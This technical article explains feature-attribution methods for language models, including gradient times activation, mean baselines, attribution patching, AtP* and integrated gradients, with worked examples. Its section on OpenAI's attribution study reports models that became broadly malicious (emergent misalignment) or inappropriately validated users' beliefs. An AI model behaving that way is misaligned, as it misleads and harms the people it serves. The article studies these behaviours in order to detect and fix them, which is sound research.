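A feature can be absent at the token where the model makes its prediction and still be active earlier in the prompt. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* gives an example from a task in which a model has to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. The researchers took the 100 features with the highest attribution scores and at first ablated them only at the final token. Ninety-eight were always off there because they acted mainly at the names. When the researchers instead ablated each feature wherever it was active, they could test all 100.

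That experiment used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much ablation changed the model's whole probability distribution. The divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so it is at its minimum before anything is ablated, and its gradient there is zero. A gradient estimate would therefore be zero for both active and absent features, which is why the researchers ran actual ablations. A zero score suggests that a feature is absent only if the metric's gradient is nonzero.

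To average a feature's score over prompts, we have to multiply its activation by its gradient on each prompt first, because Guo and colleagues show that the average ablation effect depends on how the two vary together, as well as on the average of each. Suppose a feature is on in one prompt out of 100, with an activation of 10 and a gradient of 2, and its gradient is zero on the other 99. Its average score is 20/100 = 0.2. If we average the activation (0.1) and the gradient (0.02) before multiplying, we get 0.002, a hundred times too small. The correct average still includes a zero for each of the 99 prompts where the feature is absent, so a feature that determines the answer on a few prompts can rank below one with a slight effect on all of them.

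### An early use: basketball against golf

In March 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team used gradient times activation to find the features behind a single factual answer. This was the Michael Jordan prompt described earlier, where the metric compares "basketball" with "golf". The team worked with an 18-layer model and an SAE for layer 9, and scored each feature at the token "Jordan" by

attrᵢ = aᵢ · (dᵢ · ∇ₓL)

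where aᵢ is the feature's activation and L is the logit difference.

One feature scored clearly higher than the rest. In other texts, it activated most strongly on words such as "layup", "half-court" and "point guard". The same procedure found a baseball feature for Babe Ruth and a tennis feature for Serena Williams. Earlier work on this task had used the names of about 1,500 athletes, but the team found the basketball feature from one sentence. They then looked for attention heads that would turn the feature into a higher logit for "basketball". The strongest five were in layers 11, 13 and 14.

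Several features that respond to the ends of names, such as "Judas Priest" and "John Cena", also had sizeable scores for "Jordan" and "Ruth" but not for "Williams". The team guessed that the model links tennis with the first name Serena but needs the full name for Jordan and Ruth. To check, they changed the surnames of a handful of athletes to Smith. The model's answer stayed the same for every athlete whose original name had a low score on the "Judas Priest" feature, and got worse for those with high scores. This supports the guess more strongly than a plausible feature label would, because the scores predicted how the model would respond to new text.

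Anthropic asked readers to treat these results like early experiments a colleague describes at a lab meeting. The example also has the blind spot described above. If a feature for golfers was off at "Jordan", its absence helped keep the metric high, but the list could not show this.

### GradSAE: masking features in question answering

*Beyond Input Activations* tested the score more systematically. Its method, GradSAE, multiplies each feature's gradient by its activation, although the name suggests that it ranks features by gradient alone. The method averages the result over the input tokens and keeps only features with a positive score.

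The researchers used SQuAD, a standard set of questions about passages that average about 120 words, with answers that average about three. The main experiments used an SAE with about 131,000 features at layer 9 of Gemma 2 9B Instruct, of which about 103 were active on an average input. The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly, so accuracy began at 100%. They set the highest-ranked features to zero at every token and counted how many answers still matched the correct one exactly. For comparison, they did the same with features ranked by average activation alone.

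| Features masked | Exact match, ranked by activation | Exact match, ranked by gradient times activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.79% | 80.45% |
| 10 | 91.81% | 51.21% |
| 20 | 85.47% | 39.48% |
| 30 | 75.42% | 37.80% |
| About 51 (half the number active at the last token) | 53.42% | 30.58% |

Masking the ten features with the highest activation-weighted scores lowered exact match by almost 49 points, compared with about 8 points for the ten most active features. Masking the lowest-ranked features had little effect under either ranking, and exact match stayed at about 98% or higher.

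The gap was wider at later layers. When about half as many features were masked as were active, exact match was 73.83% at layer 20 and 69.52% at layer 31 with the activation ranking, compared with 9.06% and 6.53% with the activation-weighted ranking. The pattern also held for Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct, where exact match after masking ten features was 80.02% with the activation ranking and 58.14% with the activation-weighted ranking.

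When the researchers asked different questions about the same passage, about 90% of the top features by activation stayed the same from one question to the next, compared with only about 50% of the top features by activation-weighted score. This suggests that the two rankings differ because the gradient depends on the particular answer, while much the same features activate each time because most of the text is identical.

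These results show that strong activation is a poor predictor of a feature's effect. The study does not rank features by gradient alone, so it cannot show whether multiplying by the activation improves on that. The test also favours gradient times activation, because masking a feature measures the effect that this score estimates.

In one experiment, the researchers also added features. They took two questions about the same passage, removed the top features for one question and inserted the top features for the other at the strengths they had on that question. With ten features, the model gave the answer to the other question in 7.99% of cases, against 4.59% for features ranked by activation. Some of the inserted features may have been absent on the original question, so an activation-weighted score computed on one prompt can suggest absent features to try on another. The effect was small,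 and it shrank when the researchers exchanged more features because the model's output began to break down.

### OpenAI's attribution study

In work published in December 2025, Dupre la Tour and Mossing at OpenAI applied the score to a model's bad behaviour and replaced the zero baseline with an average. An earlier OpenAI method compared a model before and after harmful training and selected the features whose activation changed most. Researchers then steered the model with each selected feature to test whether it affected the behaviour. That method needs two closely related models, and it can miss important features because the features that change most do not necessarily cause the behaviour.

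The newer method takes one model and a completion C, an answer that shows the behaviour. Let L be the model's loss on that completion, which is lower when the completion is more probable. At each token t of the prompt, let aₜ be the activations at a middle layer and gₜ the gradient of L there. The score of feature i is

δᵢ,ₜ = −(gₜ · dᵢ) × ((aₜ − ā) · dᵢ)

where ā is the average activation over a large set of prompts. The score estimates how much the loss would rise under mean ablation, if the network's activation along dᵢ went to its average value.

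The formula measures a feature by aₜ · dᵢ, the projection of the activations onto its decoder direction, rather than by its SAE activation. The two can differ because decoder directions are not at right angles. An active feature with a strength of 10 adds 1 to the projection onto an absent feature's direction if the cosine between their directions is 0.1. A feature with zero SAE activation can therefore have a projection above its average and get a score as though it were active.

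To focus on the behaviour, the researchers sample a second completion C′ from the same prompt, one without the behaviour, and subtract its scores. They then average over tokens and over many pairs. A language model reads from left to right, so the activations on the prompt are the same for both completions. Only the gradients differ, and the difference between the two scores is

((gₜ′ − gₜ) · dᵢ) × ((aₜ − ā) · dᵢ)

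where gₜ′ is the gradient of the loss on C′. This is the activation-weighted score for a metric that compares the two completions, just as the logit difference compares basketball with golf. A feature can't rank highly by being more active for the bad completion, because its activation is shared. It has to be unusually active or inactive on the prompt and also affect the two completions differently.

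Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried this on two kinds of behaviour. First, a model trained to give inaccurate health information had become generally malicious on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. They sampled 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned completions for this behaviour. Second, a model sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. Here they sampled 148 pairs of appropriate and undesirable completions.

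For each case, they took the 100 features with the largest difference in attribution and steered the models with each one. They subtracted the feature's direction in the misaligned model to see whether the behaviour became rarer, and added it in a separate aligned model to see whether the behaviour appeared. GPT-5 graded the answers for emergent misalignment. They repeated the tests with the 100 features whose activation differed most between the misaligned and aligned models.

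In both cases, the attribution list contained more features that could steer the model in either direction and had a larger average effect. Many of its top features for emergent misalignment also had telling associations, such as "outrage", "murdering", "fraudulent" and "hypocrisy". This advantage can't be credited to the gradient alone, because the lists also differ in their source. The attribution list includes the gradient and comes from pairs of completions by a single model, while the other list omits the gradient and comes from two models.

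The same feature came first by attribution in both cases. It responds most strongly to heated political argument, and steering with it makes the model's answers aggressive and inflammatory, so the researchers call it the "provocative" feature. Adding it to the aligned models raised misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other feature on either list. (These are presumably percentage points, at least for misalignment, since the aligned model in that case showed none to begin with.)

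The researchers intend attribution to find the features that actually caused a completion, which are both able to cause it and active on the prompt. They therefore recommend computing attribution on answers the model itself produced, because an answer written by someone else, or by another model, may have little to do with the features that were active.

In the steering tests, subtracting a feature from the misaligned model shows whether it was contributing to the behaviour, although subtracting a fixed amount can push the activations past the point where the feature is off. Adding it to an aligned model shows only whether it could cause the behaviour. The 53% and 40% figures come from adding the feature, so the largest published effects are evidence about what features could cause, even though the ranking was designed to find features that did contribute.

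### How a mean baseline gives credit for absence

With a mean baseline, the formula does not quite pick out "active" features. Dupre la Tour and Mossing say the highest scores go to directions that raise the completion's probability and are well above their average. But a score is also positive when a direction lowers that probability and is below its average.

To see this, let m be the log-probability of the completion, which is −L. The score becomes

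δ = (slope of m along d) × (projection on this prompt − average projection)

Suppose that strengthening a direction would make the completion less probable, so its slope is negative. If the direction is also weaker than usual on this prompt, the difference in projection is negative too. The product of the two is positive, so the direction gets credit for the completion because it opposes it less than it does on average. This is the missing opposition described at the start, which can never receive a score with a zero baseline.

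The documentation for SHAP, a software library based on Lundberg and Lee's method, has a real example. SHAP's *Sentiment Analysis with Logistic Regression* trains a linear model to tell positive from negative film reviews by the words in them. With a linear model and independent words, the score of each word is

φᵢ = βᵢ · (xᵢ − E[xᵢ])

where βᵢ is the word's weight, xᵢ is its value in the review and E[xᵢ] is its average over all reviews. The documentation notes that words absent from a review often matter as much as words in it, and gives "bad" as an example. A favourable review of *Twelve Monkeys* doesn't contain the word, so its value is 0, which is below average. If "bad" has a negative weight for positive reviews, its absence raises the model's confidence that the review is positive.

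This is consistent with Lundberg and Lee's missingness rule. In their framework, a missing feature is one whose value we don't know, and the method fills in a typical value. If we know that "bad" occurs zero times, we know the feature's value, so the feature is not missing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the baseline as encoding what counts as a feature's absence.

Suppose the five features in the invented network have the averages shown below. Features r and t are off on this prompt but average 1 across prompts.

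| Feature | Activation on the prompt | Average | Gradient | Score with zero baseline | Score with mean baseline | True fall in m if set to its average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| q | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| r | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| s | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| t | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Feature r scores 3 × (0 − 1) = −3, because the metric is 3 lower than it would be with an average amount of r. Feature t scores −2 × (0 − 1) = +2, because t would have lowered the metric but is absent. This is the same score as p, which is active. From the scores alone, a reader can't tell which feature raised the metric and which would have lowered it if active. Reporting the gradient and the difference from average separately would make that clear.

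The baseline does not help with q, whose gradient is still zero. It also fails for s, because of both the average and the gradient. Feature s reaches 5 when it is on, so an average of 1 means it is on in about one prompt in five. It is never at 1, and setting it to 1 has no effect on the metric, which only responds once s passes 2.5, so even a real mean ablation shows no effect. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns that an average can be highly atypical as an input, and a feature that is usually off but sometimes strongly on is a clear example.

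Lundberg and Lee's exact definition avoids the problem with s. It averages the model's output over the values a feature takes. Using the output at the feature's average value instead is an approximation that assumes the model is linear. Feature s adds 5 to the metric in one prompt out of five and nothing in the others, so it adds 1 on average. On this prompt it adds nothing, so its exact score is 0 − 1 = −1.

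For most SAE features, a mean baseline gives absence a very small score. A feature that activates at a strength of 10 on one token in 10,000 has a mean activation of 0.001, so its absence scores −0.001 times its gradient. The small score is partly justified, since a feature that is rarely on was unlikely to be on here. But the mean is only a rough estimate of the activation to expect, because it doesn't depend on what this prompt is about.

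OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, published the same month as the attribution study, describes a case where a loss of activation appears to matter. Training a model on bad advice weakened many features. The researchers steered misaligned models with each of the 1,000 features that had weakened most, and several made the models behave better. The most effective was the feature whose activation had fallen furthest, which the researchers associate with the model's usual helpful-assistant persona. Steering with it reduced misalignment to below 1% in all of their misaligned models and kept incoherent answers below 1%.

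Subtracting many of these features from the original model did much less to make it misaligned. OpenAI therefore describes them as protective, in contrast to features that actively drive misalignment. This suggests that a weakened feature can be important to fixing a behaviour even if weakening it is not enough to cause that behaviour.

The researchers found these features by comparing activations between models, but attribution with a mean baseline could in principle find them too. If strengthening the assistant feature makes a misaligned completion less probable, and the feature is below its average on the prompt, the feature gets a positive score. The weakened feature is well below its average in the original model. But its average has probably fallen in the misaligned model too, so using that average as the baseline would remove most of the score.

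The steering test in the attribution study would also count such a feature as a failure. Dupre la Tour and Mossing subtracted each top feature from the misaligned model to see whether its behaviour improved. If a feature scored highly because it was too weak, adding it would improve the behaviour instead. They don't report how many of their top 100 features were below average, so some that had little effect in the test may have been steered in the wrong direction.

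## Attribution patching: absence measured against a second prompt

Attribution patching uses a feature's activation on a contrast prompt as the baseline. The researcher chooses this prompt to differ from the prompt under study in one respect, so the baseline is more specific than a mean, which does not depend on what the prompt is about. A feature that is inactive on the prompt under study but active on the contrast prompt then gets a score. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* gives the first account of the method, which he worked on at Anthropic in early 2022 as a substitute for activation patching that needs less compute.

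### The formula and the invented network

Instead of rerunning the network, attribution patching uses the gradient to estimate how far the metric would move if a feature's activation went from z to z′, its value on the contrast prompt:

change in m ≈ (z′ − z)·(g · d)

Here g is the gradient of the metric on the prompt under study and d is the feature's decoder direction. For an attention head or a whole layer, whose activation is a list of numbers, the estimate multiplies each number's difference by its gradient and adds up the products. The formula is the activation-weighted score with z′ as the baseline and the sign reversed. The sign is reversed because the formula gives the effect of moving the feature to the baseline.

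For an absent feature, z = 0 and the estimate is z′·(g · d). This is the scaled gradient score, with the feature's strength on the contrast prompt in place of its typical strength. If the feature is off in the contrast prompt too, the estimate is zero whatever the gradient. This matches the patch's true effect, since the patch would replace zero with zero. Most features in a large dictionary are off in both prompts.

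Suppose we give the invented network, m = 2p + min(q, 3) + 3r + max(0, 2s − 5) − 2t, a contrast prompt on which p = 2, q = 4, r = 2, s = 5 and t = 0. The metric is 18 on this prompt, compared with 7 on the prompt under study.

| Feature | Activation on the prompt | Activation on the contrast prompt | Score, gradient from the prompt | Score, gradient from the contrast prompt | Exact patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
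| p | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| q | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| r | 0 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| s | 0 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| t | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Features p and q score zero because they are the same on both prompts, although they account for the whole metric on the prompt under study. The exact patches for r and s add up to 11, the difference in the metric between the two prompts. Attribution patching gives the exact effect of r with the gradient from either prompt. It gives s a score of zero when the gradient comes from the prompt under study, because s is below its threshold there and the slope is zero. When the gradient comes from the contrast prompt, s is above its threshold and the slope is 2, so the score is 5 × 2 = 10, twice the true effect.

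Feature t scores zero either way because nothing in the contrast prompt activates it. Its gradient score is −2, and switching it on at its usual strength of 3 would lower the metric by 6. A different contrast prompt, with t = 3, would give it a score of −6.

The contrast prompt therefore determines which absent features can appear in the explanation. This is partly an advantage, since a similar prompt that activates a feature is evidence that the feature might have been active on the original prompt. But the researcher has to think of the right contrast prompt. In the refusal study, the gradient score identified a feature for sexual violence on a request about hugging, without a second prompt. Attribution patching could have found that feature only if the researchers had already written a contrast prompt that activated it.

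### Which run to edit

The gradient describes the effect of small changes to one run of the network, so researchers should take it from the run they intend to edit. Papers on patching usually call the prompt that produces some behaviour "clean" and the other prompt "corrupted". Nanda inserts clean activations into the corrupted run and takes the gradient there. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) do the reverse in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, inserting corrupted activations into the clean run, as do Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) in *AtP**.

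Inserting a clean activation tests whether it is enough to restore the behaviour. Inserting a corrupted one tests whether the behaviour depends on the activation it replaces. The answers can differ completely when two features work together. Suppose two features are off on the prompt under study and on in the contrast prompt:

| The behaviour requires | Switching one feature on in the prompt under study | Switching one feature off in the contrast prompt |
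|---|---|---|
| Both features | No effect | Full effect |
| Either feature | Full effect | No effect |

The gradient can also miss absent features that affect the metric only in combination. If the metric is r × s and both features are off, the slope with respect to each is zero because the other feature is zero. On a contrast prompt where both equal 1, each slope is 1. Testing only the effect of turning on one absent feature will miss every pair of this kind, so it is worth patching in both directions.

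If we ask why a model did not refuse a prompt, refusal is the behaviour and that prompt is the corrupted one. Switching on its absent features means patching in Nanda's direction, but most of the systematic evidence on accuracy comes from the opposite direction. Kramár and colleagues compared the two directions once, on a task about names. Their improved method did noticeably worse in Nanda's direction, and they have no satisfactory explanation.

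Suppose the original prompt is about the Colosseum, the contrast prompt is about the Eiffel Tower, and the metric is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Nanda warns that a patch can raise this metric either by supplying information about the Eiffel Tower or by destroying information about the Colosseum. Nanda suspects that the model recognises the two landmarks at different tokens, so patching one token supplies the Eiffel Tower information and patching another destroys the Colosseum information. With SAE features, the sign of z′ − z helps to separate these cases, because it is positive when the patch switches on an absent feature and negative when the patch switches off an active one.

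### Choosing the contrast prompt

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* notes that activation patching has many variants, with little consensus on how to set it up. Nanda generally prefers two prompts identical except for one detail. His main example is a sentence in which John and Mary go to a store and John gives a bag to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". In the contrast prompt, Mary gives the bag. The subtraction removes what the two sentences share and leaves the differences related to who is giving the bag to whom.

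The subtraction also hides the computation that predicts a name should come next, because both prompts share it. Studying that computation requires a different second prompt, perhaps one that calls for another kind of word.

Changing several details at once causes a different problem, because attribution patching scores each component with everything else held fixed. In Nanda's example, patching in only the token "Bill" or only "Gates" has little effect on the answer to a question about Bill Gates, because the network needs both tokens to recognise the name. Patching a later feature that represents Bill Gates should work, because by then the network has combined the two. For absent features, this suggests scoring a layer late enough to contain the combined concept.

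The two prompts should also line up token by token. Otherwise z and z′ may come from different parts of the sentence, and a feature can seem absent from one prompt when it is actually active at another position.

An unrelated contrast prompt saves this work. Kramár and colleagues tried two text fragments with nothing in common, one about worries over a festival and one about rules and regulations, and attribution patching was only somewhat less effective at finding the components with the largest exact effects. This is reassuring about the approximation, but the exact effects are less informative here. The absent features that get a score are those related to the second text's subject, and few of them are likely to be plausible alternatives on the first.

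### Cost and accuracy

GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model, has 1,200 attention heads. Nanda calculates that exact patching of each head at each token of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, which together use about as much compute as four forward passes, or about 30,000 times less than exact patching. This ratio grows with the number of components. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token for Chinchilla 70B, a large DeepMind model, on a 1,024-token prompt.

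SAE features need fewer exact patches than the dictionary size suggests, because a feature that is off in both prompts needs no run. With fewer than 300 features active on an average token, as in Claude 3 Sonnet, two prompts of 100 tokens would involve at most about 60,000 feature activations to patch, even with a dictionary of 34 million. Kramár and colleagues make a similar point about the sparseness of SAEs, and also suggest using gradient estimates to find SAE features that would have a large effect if activated. The gradient score can do this for features that are inactive in the contrast prompt.

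Nanda tested the approximation on GPT-2 Small with the sentences about John and Mary. The estimates were close to exact patching for the outputs of attention heads and most layers, but poor for the first feed-forward layer and for the residual stream, the running total of activations that every layer reads and adds to. He thinks much of the error comes from layer normalisation, which rescales the activations to a standard size before each layer. Scaling all the activations up together therefore has no effect after this step, and the gradient in that direction is zero. This causes little error when the patch is small, but replacing the entire residual stream is a large change. A single SAE feature is usually a small part of the stream, so its estimates should be among the more accurate ones.

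He recommends using the method to make a shortlist, which the researcher then checks with exact patches. A false positive adds one run to that check, while a false negative is left off the shortlist and never checked. On this view, the score of 10 for feature s is a much less serious error than the score of 0, and a second backward pass, on the contrast prompt, is a precaution that takes little compute.

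### From components to connections

A score for a feature shows how much it matters but not which later parts of the network would respond to it. To find out, a researcher can score the edges between components. The edge from component u to a later component v carries what u contributes to v's input, and its score is

(u's output on the contrast prompt − u's output on the prompt under study) · (gradient of the metric with respect to v's input)

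The gradient here includes only the influence that passes through v. Nanda gives this formula in his first account, with results for GPT-2 Small. If u is an absent feature, its edge scores indicate which heads and layers would carry its effect to the metric. This method uses the same passes through the network as before, but now requires a dot product for every pair of components.

Syed and colleagues turned the formula into a procedure called edge attribution patching. It scores every edge and keeps those with the highest absolute scores as the "circuit", the part of the network that performs the task. They compared it with Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC), which removes edges after testing them with exact patches. The three tasks were choosing the right name, completing a description in Python code, and giving a year later than the one in the prompt. They treated the circuits that earlier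 researchers had worked out by hand as the correct answers. Edge attribution patching recovered the circuit better than ACDC on two of the tasks.

On the Python task, the scores themselves correlated only weakly with exact patches (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large. For the edge with the largest error, Syed and colleagues moved the activation gradually from one prompt's value to the other's. The metric rose steeply at first and then levelled off, so the initial slope overestimated the total change. For feature s, the metric is flat at first and then steep, so the initial slope misses the effect altogether. Neither kind of error affects the benchmark result as long as the important edges rank above the others, and the benchmark's circuits, which were found by hand, are also imperfect.

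The ranking also discards the sign of each score. That is reasonable for finding a circuit, but a researcher studying absent features should keep the signs.

### AtP* and two causes of false negatives

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind were the first to systematically compare attribution patching with other fast substitutes for exact patching. They found two common reasons why attribution patching misses important components, and their corrected version, AtP*, addresses both.

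One cause is saturated attention. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each token so far, and the softmax function turns the results into weights that add up to 1. These weights determine how much the head copies from each token. When a weight is close to 0 or 1, a small change in the query or key hardly changes it, so the gradient is almost zero. A large change from a patch can still change the weight a lot. Suppose a token has a weight of 0.999 and a patch to its key lowers the token's pre-softmax score by 10. The gradient predicts that the weight will fall to about 0.989, but it actually falls to about 0.04.

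AtP* corrects this by calculating the attention weights exactly from the patched query or key and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two forward passes. The same method corrects the score for s in the invented network. The term max(0, 2s − 5) is 0 on the prompt under study and 5 on the contrast prompt, and the metric rises by 1 for each unit of that term, so the corrected score is 5. This works because the threshold comes immediately after s. An SAE feature can influence queries and keys in every later layer, so recalculating one step will not remove all of the error.

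The other cause is cancellation. A component may raise the metric directly and lower it through later layers, or the reverse. Suppose the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a true total of +1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value.

The remedy, GradDrop, runs one backward pass for each layer of the network, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. It then averages the absolute values of the resulting scores, with a small adjustment for the component's own layer. In the example, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect leaves an estimate of 10. With 12 layers, the average is 1.0, which equals the true effect only by coincidence, and the component is no longer negligible. Because GradDrop averages absolute values, it also loses the sign.

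Kramár and colleagues tested these methods on Pythia, a family of open language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They measured how many forward passes each method needed to find the components with the largest exact effects, counting the passes used to check those components. The main prompts were a pair in which the model names the country that Barcelona or Beijing is in and a pair in which someone gives a drink to Jessica or Michael. They also used 120 pairs of sentences with different names and 100 pairs that call for "a" or "an".

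Plain attribution patching beat every alternative that did not use gradients, including exact patching in random order and patching components in groups, and AtP* improved on it. For attention in the 12-billion-parameter model, most of the gain on the Barcelona pair came from recalculating the attention weights. GradDrop recovered a few neurons that plain attribution patching had badly underrated. For the three most important of these, the ratio of direct to total effect was 5.35, 12.2 and 0, against a median of 0.77 for neurons that have a direct effect. The two high ratios fit the cancellation explanation, but the third neuron has no direct effect to cancel.

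Cancellation depends heavily on the particular prompts, so averaging over many prompt pairs reduced GradDrop's benefit. The AtP* paper recommends the full AtP* method for a single pair. For many pairs, it recommends the attention correction alone for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons.

The study evaluates rankings, not how close the estimated effects are to the exact ones, and it does not test SAE features. Its metric was the log-probability of the right answer, which Heimersheim and Nanda warn can saturate. Kramár and colleagues think the logit difference might suit attribution patching better, because it is linear in the final logits.

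They also offer a check for missed components. After removing the components with the highest scores, the researcher patches random groups of the rest and uses the results to put a statistical limit on the largest effect remaining among them. The check covers an absent feature only if the contrast prompt activates it, so feature t stays at zero however many groups the researcher patches.

### Position and other later refinements

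Edge attribution patching normally sums an edge's scores over all the tokens in a prompt. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) show in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that this distorts the ranking in two ways. An edge that scores +100 at one token and −100 at another totals zero, and an edge with a small score at many tokens can outrank one with a large score at a single token. On the task with names in GPT-2 Small, allowing cancellation between tokens changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, compared with 3.9% when they changed only the sample of sentences. The corresponding figures for the effect of many small scores were 17.5% and 3.6%.

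Their method scores each edge separately at each token. It also adds edges between tokens, which run through attention. It estimates the scores of these edges much as AtP* does, by recalculating the head's output with one patched query, key or value before applying the gradient. On the task about years, its circuits matched the full model's behaviour about as well as circuits that ignored position, with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Its circuits were also smaller for a given accuracy on the other tasks, including tests with Meta's Llama 3 8B.

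Haklay and colleagues compare prompts of different lengths by dividing each one into labelled spans, so that "war" in one sentence corresponds to "Black Plague" in another. A language model can write and apply the labels. This makes it easier to find a contrast prompt for an absent feature, because the two prompts no longer need to match token for token.

Other refinements deal with the curvature that a single gradient ignores. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability methods, describes a version of edge attribution patching by Hanna and colleagues that uses integrated gradients, averaging the gradient along the path between the two prompts. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) keeps the gradient at one end and adds a correction for how fast it is changing there. One additional calculation gives the quadratic part of the error, which is dominant, and leaves a smaller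 remainder. This should help with a smooth curve, but it would not help with s, which has no curvature below its threshold.

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) uses the fact that a few components cause most of the error. In GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the error, and a component's error on one set of prompts was a good predictor of its error on another. A few exact patches can therefore correct much of the total error. An absent feature that activates in only one contrast prompt has no errors on other prompts from which to estimate a correction.

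The accuracy of the approximation also depends on the network. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) studies two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. In one of them, π0.5, attribution patching and exact patching had no significant correlation (r = 0.089). For one type of input change, which the study calls directional, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect, but exact patching found a negative one.

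## Integrated gradients: averaging the gradient between off and on

Attribution patching gave feature s in the invented network a score of 0 with the gradient from one prompt and 10 with the gradient from the other, although its true effect was 5. Each gradient is the slope at one end of the feature's change from off to on. Integrated gradients averages the slope over the whole change, which gives 5. Google researchers introduced the method in 2017 to explain predictions by pixels and words. Others have since applied it inside networks, to SAE features and to the connections between components.

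### A unit that is off but carries information

The problem that the method addresses was already known. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, pointed out that a common type of unit has a gradient of zero when it is not firing, and yet its silence can carry information. Their example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and one hidden unit, y. These formulas reproduce its numbers:

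y = max(0, 2 + x₁ + 2x₂)

output = 0.1 + 0.2y

When both inputs have their usual value of 0, y is 2 and the output is 0.5. When both are −1, y is off and the output falls to 0.1. The inputs caused the fall, but the gradient of the output with respect to each of them is zero there, because a slight change in either leaves y off.

DeepLIFT, proposed by Shrikumar and colleagues, compares each unit with its value on a reference input. Here y is 2 below its reference value, which accounts for the whole fall of 0.4. DeepLIFT divides that fall between the inputs in proportion to how much each contributed to the change in y, so x₁ gets −0.13 and x₂ gets −0.27.

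The example contains two separate problems. The unit y has a useful gradient of 0.2, but its activation is zero, so gradient times activation gives it zero attribution. Comparing its activation with a reference value of 2 fixes this. The inputs differ from their reference values, but their gradients are zero, so their attribution stays zero if we only add a reference value. An absent feature can have both problems, as s does. Integrated gradients solves only the zero-gradient problem.

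### The formula and completeness

Suppose a set of features moves from starting values a to final values b. The integrated-gradients score of feature i is

IGᵢ = (bᵢ − aᵢ) × ∫₀¹ gᵢ(a + α(b − a)) dα

where gᵢ is the gradient of the metric with respect to feature i, and α runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The integral is the average gradient along a straight line from a to b, with all the features moving together. In the DeepLIFT example, y stays on for the first two-thirds of the line from (0, 0) to (−1, −1). The average gradients are therefore 0.13 and 0.27, and the scores are −0.13 and −0.27, the same as DeepLIFT's.

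Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, prove that the scores have a property they call completeness:

sum of all IGᵢ = m(b) − m(a)

At each small step along the line, every feature changes the metric by its gradient times the distance it moves. Adding these amounts over the features gives the change in the metric for that step, and adding up the changes from all the steps gives the total change. The proof also covers functions with sharp corners, such as max(0, x).

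In the invented network, m = 2p + min(q, 3) + 3r + max(0, 2s − 5) − 2t, the prompt under study has p = 2, q = 4 and the rest off. The contrast prompt adds r = 2 and s = 5. The scores for two paths are:

| Feature | From all features off to the prompt under study | From the prompt under study to the contrast prompt |
|---|---|---|
| p | 2 × 2 = 4 | 0 |
| q | 4 × 0.75 = 3 | 0 |
| r | 0 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
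| s | 0 | 5 × 1 = 5 |
| t | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 11 |
| Change in the metric | 0 to 7 | 7 to 18 |

Feature q has a slope of 1 for the first three-quarters of its path and 0 after that, so its average slope is 0.75. Integrated gradients therefore gives q the attribution of 3 that gradient times activation missed.

In practice, a computer replaces the integral with an average over a few points. Four steps, with the gradient taken at the middle of each, give the following for s:

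| Step | Strength of s | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.625 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.875 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.125 | 2 |
| 4 | 4.375 | 2 |

The average gradient is 1, and 5 × 1 = 5. The match is exact because the threshold at 2.5 falls between two steps. Sundararajan and colleagues take the gradient at the end of each step instead, and with five steps that would give s a score of 6. They find that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the true change, although a translation network required 100 to 1,000. If the scores don't add up to the change in the metric, as completeness requires, the researcher should use more steps.

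### Running the path from off to on

The first column of scores shows that an absent feature still scores zero with a zero baseline. The feature starts and ends at zero, so bᵢ − aᵢ is zero, and multiplying it by the averaged gradient still gives zero.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that conveys "a complete absence of signal", such as a black image. They reason that people blame an outcome on a cause by comparing it with what would have happened without the cause. That suits explanations based on what is present. To explain an outcome by something absent, we have to compare it with what would have happened if the thing had been present, so the path for an absent feature should run from zero to some chosen "on" value v.

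If only one feature changes, completeness makes its score equal to the exact effect of switching it on at strength v. We can measure the same effect with a single forward pass and no gradients, so integrated gradients saves no computation here. It saves computation only when many features change together and share the same few backward passes. If we switch on r, s and t together at their typical strengths of 2, 5 and 3, they score 6, 5 and −6. These scores add up to 5, which equals the metric's rise from 7 to 12.

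Each of those scores also equals the effect of changing that feature alone, because the terms of the invented network add. When features interact, the method divides their joint effect among them. In the earlier example of two absent features whose metric is r × s, a path that takes both from 0 to 1 gives each a score of 0.5. Integrated gradients can therefore find a pair of absent features that exact patching of one feature at a time would miss.

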